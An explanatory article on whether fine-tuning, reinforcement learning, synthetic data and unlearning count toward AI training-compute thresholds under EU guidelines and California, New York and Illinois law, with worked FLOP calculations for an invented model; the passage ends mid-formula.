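# Counting post-training and unlearning toward AI compute thresholds

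## Compute thresholds and the stages of training

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in a law or official guidance, above which an AI model's developer may have to meet extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a plan for managing the model's risks. The European Union and California both use compute thresholds. Applying one requires adding up the computation used to train the model. Modern models go through one very long training run, then shorter rounds that teach them to follow instructions or work through problems, or that sometimes remove an ability the developer does not want them to have. Whether the total includes those later rounds can determine whether a law applies to the model.

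### Counting operations

Compute thresholds for models are set in total FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) work out an example for the Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

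Three numbers are in use:

- Above 10^23 FLOP, the EU will usually treat a model as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, and it matches roughly what developers spend on a model with a billion parameters.
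- Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
- Above 10^26 operations, a model is a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers of such models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* summarises the law. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

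Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold as an initial filter, a cheap test that picks out the models worth a closer and more expensive look. Crossing it does not prove that a particular model is dangerous. They compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a website with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates. Reaching that number does not make a site dangerous either, but the number is easy to check and most sites fall below it.

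### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists, so they use compute as a proxy. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show that a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to do better at real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it.

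Each of those links is inexact. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The jump was hard to predict from the loss. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The practical advantages of measuring compute are easier to defend. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, because the estimate needs little more than the size of the model and the amount of data, which a company works out before renting tens of thousands of chips. The European Commission therefore expects providers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins, and the duty to notify can fall due while the model is still in training. Outsiders can also check the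 figure, because the company that owns the data centre knows how many chips ran and for how long, and can report that without seeing the model's design or its training data.

The amount of compute used also indicates how much a developer spends. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a chip rental price they call rather optimistic. A threshold at that level therefore exempts universities and most start-ups. It is also hard to evade, since a developer who cuts the computation while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model.

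*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. Training budgets have also grown. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26 in April 2025. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the AI Act as it stood on 27 July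 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

Regulators could answer both complaints by moving the number. They would still have to decide which computation to add up.

### What happens to a model, stage by stage

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. Training changes the parameters, and each stage of training uses different material for a different purpose.

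Pre-training comes first and gives the model its general abilities. The developer splits an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and a parameter update adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, many facts, and some skill at programming and reasoning. When given a question, a model at this stage continues the text and may not answer it.

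Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, each a request paired with a good reply. The model learns from them in the same way as in pre-training, but from a tiny fraction of the data. Its parameters change only slightly, but this is enough to make it answer questions, keep to a format, or handle the vocabulary of tax law.

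Reinforcement learning uses a set of tasks and a way to score attempts at them, rather than ready-made replies. The scorer might be a program that runs the model's code, or a second model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. The model generates attempts, called rollouts, the scorer grades them, and an update to the model's parameters makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first used this on chat models mainly to make them helpful and inoffensive, and later to train long chains of reasoning in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning complicates counting operations because a large part of the computation can go into generating rollouts, which doesn't itself change the model's parameters.

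In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, usually the larger of the two, until it imitates the teacher. Only the student's parameters change. The student picks up abilities that would have taken far more computation to learn from raw text, and most of the computation behind those abilities went into training the teacher.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. The developer assembles a forget set, for example papers on making viruses more transmissible, and a retain set of ordinary material. A common method updates the parameters so that the model gets worse on the forget set, with a penalty for any loss of quality on the retain set. This may remove the knowledge, or it may only keep the knowledge from appearing in the model's outputs. Either way, the developer uses the same chips, and the same forward and backward passes, as for training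 that adds abilities.

Training often continues after release. Developers keep fine-tuning their models to fix faults or add newer information, and where a model's parameters are public, other companies (downstream modifiers) can train it further for their own purposes. Answering users does not count as training because it uses only forward passes and does not change the parameters. However, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that, for a popular model, the computation spent on answers can eventually exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude.

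In practice, development is less orderly than this sequence. A developer may fine-tune a model, distil the result into a smaller one, apply reinforcement learning to the smaller model, and then average its parameters with those of an earlier version. The European Commission acknowledges that such techniques make it difficult to tell where one model and its lifecycle end and the next begin.

### Model M

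An invented example makes the stakes easier to see. Model M has 400 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Its developer pre-trains it on 30 trillion tokens. For large models of this type the Commission's guidelines offer an approximation,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes 4 more. For Model M:

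6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The owner of the data centre could calculate the same total from the chips used. Suppose the developer used 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for twelve weeks. The guidelines list the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second, and their worked example uses half of peak speed for training. Multiplying the number of chips by the time in seconds and half the peak speed again gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations. However, the owner could not distinguish pre-training from a later pass on the same chips using rental records alone.

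Model M is a plausible size, since Meta's Llama 3 405B has almost the same number of parameters. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article, reports an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the Llama model. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens, half of what Model M gets.

At 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Model M is at about seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, whether or not post-training is counted. It is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP below California's threshold, so counting post-training could put it over, depending on how much there is.

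A few years ago, post-training used little compute compared with pre-training. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Adding 1% to Model M's pre-training compute gives a total of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and adding 14% gives 8.2 × 10^25. Both totals are below 10^26, which the model would reach only if post-training used 39% as much compute as pre-training. With shares as small as those reported, a rule could be vague about what it counted and still classify nearly every model correctly. Such vagueness was common. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and noted that published estimates typically covered only the final pre-training run.

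Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so 39% is now a plausible figure. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in the accounting could open loopholes in laws that depend on a threshold. They also want accounting standards that do not discourage developers from reducing risk. Unlearning poses a problem for such standards however little compute it uses. Compute is a useful proxy because more of it generally means a more capable model, but an unlearning pass adds compute and, if it works, makes the model less capable in the area of concern.

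Suppose that reinforcement learning has brought Model M's training compute to just under 10^26 FLOP, and that its developer then wants to remove its knowledge of how to build biological weapons. If the compute used for this unlearning counts, even a small amount would make Model M a frontier model under Californian law. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law's total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Model M's status would therefore depend on whether removing an ability is a material modification.

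## What current rules count

California's legislature did not define "material modifications", and its other instructions for counting compute fit into one sentence. Other American lawmakers have written no more than that. The European Commission has written more than a page, so the EU's rules best show how many separate questions the count involves.

### Three European texts

Three EU texts cover the count, and they differ in legal weight. Article 51 of the AI Act, which is binding, refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model but does not explain the phrase. Recital 111, one of the numbered explanations printed before the articles, describes what that amount includes. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties themselves. The third text is an annex to the guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines are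 not binding either, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so providers have good reason to count as the Commission does.

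Under recital 111, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Other activities can also count. In every case, the developer must intend the activity to make the model more capable, and the activity must take place before deployment.

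The Commission quotes the recital in its annex and adds two tests of its own. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", whatever the developer intended. It also wants them to count any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. These tests usually give the same answer as the recital's test of intention, but not always. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to improve its mathematics, finds that it has become worse, and goes back to the earlier version. The recital's wording covers the run because the developer intended an improvement, but the Commission's general rule does not, because the run contributed nothing to the model that users get. The tests differ more over unlearning, because the developer updates parameters in order to remove an ability.

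The Commission also departs from the recital on timing. It treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run to the end of its use, so anything the provider does to it after pre-training, before or after release, is part of one lifecycle. A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP should therefore keep monitoring its compute in case later training takes the total over the threshold. Suppose a model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP at release and each update uses another 5 × 10^23. The guidelines count every update, so the third brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 and puts the model above the threshold. If "prior to deployment" means before the first release, none of these updates counts under the recital. The Commission's reading is more practical, since a provider could otherwise stay below the threshold by releasing a model early and doing much of its training afterwards.

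If Model M's developer fine-tunes it once for programming and once, separately, for medicine, both versions belong to Model M's lifecycle, because everything after pre-training counts as part of the same model. The Commission does not explain whether the developer should add the compute from the two runs together or keep a separate total for each version. The choice hardly matters for small runs, but it could matter a great deal if each version goes through months of reinforcement learning.

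### Two definitions of training compute

The annex defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and the provider compares this figure with the general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP. To determine whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider has to compare the cumulative total with 10^25 FLOP. That total can include computation that did not update the model's parameters.

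Suppose a developer trains a model with a billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens are practice problems, which the developer made by having an earlier version of the model generate 10 trillion tokens and keeping the best tenth. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, training takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating text needs only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so generating all 10 trillion tokens took another 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would put the model above 10^23, while the parameter updates alone leave it below.

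On the most likely reading, this developer only has to count the 9 × 10^22. The Commission does not say what "directly" excludes, but it gives its rule on synthetic data only for the cumulative total, which suggests that generating text falls outside the narrower definition. Small developers can then add up their training runs without tracing the source of their data, which would be difficult if they had bought it or inherited it from another team.

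Model M's pre-training alone puts it far above 10^25, so its developer has to use the cumulative total.

### What goes into the cumulative total

Synthetic data is the largest addition. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the developer needed them to find the best 10.

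Generating samples that are later discarded can take more compute than training. Suppose Model M generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions and its developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the solutions takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on the selected tenth takes 2.4 × 10^23. A developer who counted only the training would omit more than three quarters of the total compute.

The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning rollouts. The rule on private synthetic data seems to cover them, including low-scoring attempts, because they are text that a model generates for its own training and that developers rarely publish. This is an inference, and the Commission could easily clarify the rule.

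The second addition concerns models built from existing weights (parameters). When a developer averages the weights of two models or starts a new model from the weights of an old one, the compute that produced those weights counts toward the new model's total. Without this rule, a developer could reset the count to zero by calling a finished model the starting point of a new one.

Averaging can also lead to double counting. Suppose the developer fine-tunes two copies of Model M and averages the results. Both copies come from the same pre-training run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer added up all the compute behind each copy, it would count that run twice and report more than 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than it actually used. The obvious solution is to count the shared run once, but the Commission does not mention this case.

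Finally, the provider counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers involved. Under the guidelines, multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. Developers increasingly train with lower-precision numbers because chips process them faster. Switching to them saves a developer time and money but doesn't reduce its total.

### What stays out

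The Commission lists six kinds of compute that a provider may leave out of the cumulative total. It describes them as examples and warns that the list may change:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- work that improves the model only through what its developers learn, such as exploratory research or failed attempts at generating synthetic data
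- training the parent models used in distillation, which the Commission leaves out even if the parent is an earlier form of the same model
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning, or a value function, which predicts how well an unfinished attempt will score
- recomputing activations to save memory

Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass. The backward pass needs them, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. Recomputing them doesn't change what the model learns. Excluding it from the compute count gives two developers the same total for the same training, whatever hardware they own.

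Excluding evaluations also makes sense, because providers must test models with systemic risk, and counting the compute used would penalise thorough testing.

Some of the other exclusions treat similar cases differently. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps one must count the compute used to generate all 100, but if it keeps none and abandons the experiment, it can exclude all of that compute. This makes some sense, because the model cannot have learned anything from an abandoned batch. But a developer near the threshold would have a reason to discard a batch that was only slightly useful.

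The exemption for public data is harder to defend. The Commission explains that such data may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible material. That is true for a developer who collects text from the internet without knowing that a model wrote it, but not for one who generated the text, knows exactly how much compute that took, and then put it online. Under the annex's wording, the second developer seems able to exclude that compute from the total just by publishing the text.

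The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them, and a developer may run a reward model on millions of rollouts. Under the general rule, that scoring should probably count, since it helps determine what the main model learns. The exclusion also applies when the auxiliary model and the main model are the same. But training the auxiliary model then updates the main model's parameters, and the Commission says elsewhere in the annex that all such compute belongs in the total.

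Lawyers also disagree with the annex, or with each other, about distillation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute toward that of its distilled versions.

### The threshold review

EU governments were discussing a change to the threshold almost as soon as the guidelines were published. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief them on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

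In February 2026 the review appeared on a list of the Commission's priorities for the year, in an internal note seen by the news service MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the work to set aside. Bertuzzi reported that no commitment had followed by April. EU legislators amended the AI Act that summer, mostly to postpone duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The rules for general-purpose models continued as planned, with the threshold still at 10^25, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

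It is less clear whether the guidelines have changed. The European Commission's download page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives a publication date of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026. The later date is probably an error, though it could refer to a revised text.

A higher threshold would not necessarily change what providers count. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement them with benchmarks and other indicators. Recital 111 describes the cumulative amount of compute, and the detailed lists of what to count are in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise when it sees a need. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold to 10^26 without resolving any of the uncertainties about rollouts and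 merged weights.

### The first American rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought the 10^26 figure into American law. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both thresholds were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order did not define training, and its threshold passage did not mention fine-tuning. A company could have argued equally well that "was trained" referred to the pre-training run alone or to everything up to the model's release.

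The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Its examples included reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, so fine-tuning counted as training. But the duty to report applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations, and the proposal didn't explain whether a company should add successive runs together. If Model M's developer follows pre-training with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold. But if the two stages count as separate runs, each is well below it and the company has nothing to report.

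President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. His administration has since issued its own order, which sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models". According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that order contains no compute figure and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency. For now, the binding American thresholds are in state law.

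### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025) keeps the old order's figure and its reference to "integer or floating-point operations". It adds a sentence, absent from the order, requiring the total to include computing for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer makes to an existing foundation model. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

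New York adopted the same wording through an amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the two states' laws. It gave 10^26 for both but mentioned counting fine-tuning only for California. Legislators then replaced the Act's text. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in the version introduced in January, repeats California's sentence word for word. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

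Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains the same sentence. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The shared sentence about post-training is in practice a national standard, because the three laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. Crowell & Moring conclude that the laws cover practically every major developer in the world.

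The sentence resolves the question that the Commerce Department left open. Compute from later runs is added to the first run's total with no time limit, so an update years after release still counts. With 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, Model M is a frontier model in all three states. But the sentence leaves three other questions unanswered.

First, it is unclear which modifications must be "material" to count. On one reading, all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, however little they change the model, and only other kinds of modification must be material. On another, the word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of material modifications, so a trivial fine-tuning run would not count. None of the three legislatures defined the term. California requires large developers to explain how they decide when a model is "substantially modified"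 enough to need a new transparency report, but the statute does not connect that phrase to the compute count.

None of the three definitions mentions unlearning. A developer who performs it with ordinary training steps on a forget set could reasonably call it fine-tuning. It would then count under the first reading, whether or not removing an ability is material. To exclude it, a developer would have to rely on the second reading or argue that "fine-tuning" means training towards better performance.

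Second, the legislatures did not specify what belongs to each stage. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning is broad. It most naturally includes generating rollouts, since the model learns from them, and it might include training the reward model, which the European Commission leaves out. Synthetic data for the original training run is harder to place because the developer may have generated it months earlier, on other machines, for several models at once.

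Third, none of the three laws has a list of exclusions, and for Model M that could be decisive. If its developer discarded all activations during pre-training and recomputed them, each token would need a second forward pass. The number of operations per parameter per token would rise from 6 to 8, and the chips would perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations during pre-training. The European Commission would still accept a figure of 7.2 × 10^25. Under the state laws, a model is a frontier model if it "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which on a literal reading includes recomputing activations. Model M would then reach the threshold with only another 4 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of its pre-training compute as the Commission counts it. A court might well reject this reading, since it would be strange for a legal duty to depend on how much memory a developer's chips have, but nothing in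 the text rules it out.

The states differ slightly on when a developer's duties begin. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A developer who begins pre-training Model M with firm plans for 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier developer from the start. Illinois dropped the reference to intention, so it is less clear whether the developer qualifies during pre-training.

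By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of "frontier model". It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Counting open-ended later modifications makes it harder to predict, determine and verify whether the law applies. The legislature would have to make any change to the text. New York's new AI office will also report on possible changes to its state's law starting in 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same starting in 2029.

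### The rules compared

Several entries rely on the most natural reading of the text because it does not name the activity. "Private" data here means data that is not publicly accessible.

| Activity | EU, 10^23 test | EU, 10^25 test | California, New York, Illinois | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce proposal of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
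| Supervised fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted | Unclear | Counted, perhaps as a separate run |
| Reinforcement learning: parameter updates | Counted | Counted | Counted | Unclear | Counted, perhaps as a separate run |
| Reinforcement learning: generating rollouts | Unclear, probably not | Unclear, probably counted | Unclear, probably counted | Unclear | Unclear |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Unclear, probably not | Counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
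| Generating public synthetic data | Unclear, probably not | Not counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Earlier training of merged or reused weights | Unclear | Counted | Reused: counted; merged: unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Not counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Not counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
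| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not counted | Not counted | Unclear, probably not | Unclear, probably not | Unclear, probably not |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recomputed activations | Unclear | Not counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The developer's own training after release | Counted | Counted | Counted | Unclear | Counted, perhaps as a separate run |
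| Unlearning by parameter updates | Counted | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

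## How the compute of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is calculated

Once a provider knows which activities to count, it can calculate the compute used by each in two ways. It can work out from the model's design how many operations each token takes and multiply by the number of tokens. Or it can multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. For pre-training, the two methods usually give similar answers. For reinforcement learning, they can differ a lot, because each token passes through the model several times and the chips work much faster in some passes than in others.

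### Where the 6 comes from

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, and the European Commission cites the paper for it. Of the 6 operations per parameter, 2 are for the forward pass, which takes each token through the model's layers in order.

*CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for code, explains that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it produces two results for each layer. One is how the error would change if each parameter changed, which is used to update the parameters. The other is how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each result takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4P operations per token and the whole step takes 6P. The update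 adds almost no compute per token because it adjusts each parameter only once per batch, and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Repeats matter in fine-tuning because developers often go through a small dataset several times. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trains a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. If Model M's developer fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of sample conversations, going through them three times, D is 6 billion and the fine-tuning takes 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.02% of the pre-training compute.

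### When 6P is the wrong figure

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The other sub-networks aren't used in the computation for that token, so P should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends this method. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. If a provider used the total for a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, it would report twenty times the actual compute.

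Fine-tuning often leaves most of the model frozen. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, the developer trains only a small set of added parameters. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, which takes 2P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters. The backward pass takes another 2P to carry the error back through the frozen layers to the trainable parts, but it can skip calculating how each frozen parameter should change. The total is therefore about 4P per token. If only the last few layers are trainable, the backward pass can stop there, and the earlier layers take only 2 operations per parameter for each token.

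Researchers count the compute for frozen weights differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts a LoRA update as 85% of the compute of a full update, plus a little for the trainable part, whereas counting operations gives two thirds. For a run of this kind on 6 billion tokens, the difference is far too small to matter for Model M, but it would matter for a company that did months of reinforcement learning with most of the weights frozen.

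Long texts push the cost up. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it, and the work grows with the length of the text. The 6P figure leaves this out. From Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the extra work as a share of the rest is roughly

S / (12 × d),

where S is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Let Model M have 130 layers and a width of 16,000, which gives it about 400 billion parameters. On texts of 8,000 tokens, attention adds 4%. On texts of 192,000 tokens, it doubles the cost.

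The Commission's version of this test, given in a footnote, seems to contain a slip. It compares one twelfth of the text's length with the number of parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compare it with the model's width. By the Commission's version, Model M could process texts of more than a trillion tokens before attention's compute mattered.

Leaving out attention has made little difference to pre-training counts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one. The omission can matter more in reinforcement learning for reasoning, because the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. The figures below for Model M's reinforcement learning leave out attention, as most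 published counts do. Including it would add about 17% to each figure if the rollouts were 32,000 tokens long.

### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning costs more per token than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to write the text first. A common method for training reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the update favours those that score above the group's average. Its cost per token has these parts:

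- Generating the rollout takes a forward pass, at 2P.
- A frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, reads the rollout, at another 2P. The developer uses it to penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.
- The update takes a forward and a backward pass, at 6P.

The total is 10P FLOP per token, or 8P without a reference model, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives both figures. The model processes its own rollout again for the update because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of a forward pass, and the software that generates text quickly does not keep them. Developers therefore generate with one program and train with another, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8P per token for a rollout the model generated and 6P for a worked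 answer from elsewhere. One of its runs had 50 steps, each with 128 questions and 8 rollouts per question, and the rollouts averaged 4,200 tokens. That makes 215 million tokens and, at 8P per token for a model of about 7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Software details can change the total. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. If the developer makes one update per batch, it can take the older probabilities from the update's forward pass. Calculating them separately raises the compute to 12P, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). *sGPO* (2026) lists parts that add up to 10P but uses 12P per trained token in its formula for the total.

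Other methods run more models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the work for several of them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, adds a critic (also called a value function). The critic learns alongside the main model, so it needs a forward pass to make its predictions and then a full training step of its own. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids generation during training by using a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The table applies the paper's breakdown on the assumption that every model has P parameters and that the developer trains on every rollout.

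| Method | Generation | Reference model | Reward model | Critic | Update | Total per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | 6P | 6P |
| Fine-tuning with most weights frozen | – | – | – | – | 4P | 4P |
| DPO | – | 2P | – | – | 6P | 8P |
| GRPO, a program scores the answers | 2P | 2P | – | – | 6P | 10P |
| GRPO, a reward model scores the answers | 2P | 2P | 2P | – | 6P | 12P |
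| PPO | 2P | 2P | 2P | 8P | 6P | 20P |

The reward model is often smaller than the main model. Scoring takes hardly any operations when a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. But some reward models grade each step of an argument and may need many passes over the same rollout.

The table also leaves out wasted computation, though most training runs have some. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, none is above average, so the model can learn nothing from the group and the developer may drop it. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out multi-step tasks, dropped such groups and found that generation took 89% of the operations and training only 11%. Without discards or re-reading, generation would take 25% by the same formula. The reported split means that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation, including prompts,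 for every token in an update. Search can widen the gap further. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in training and about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues.

A usable formula therefore has to keep generated tokens apart from trained ones, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does. With a reference model and a reward model, it becomes

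C ≈ 2 × P × G + 8 × P × U + 2 × R × G,

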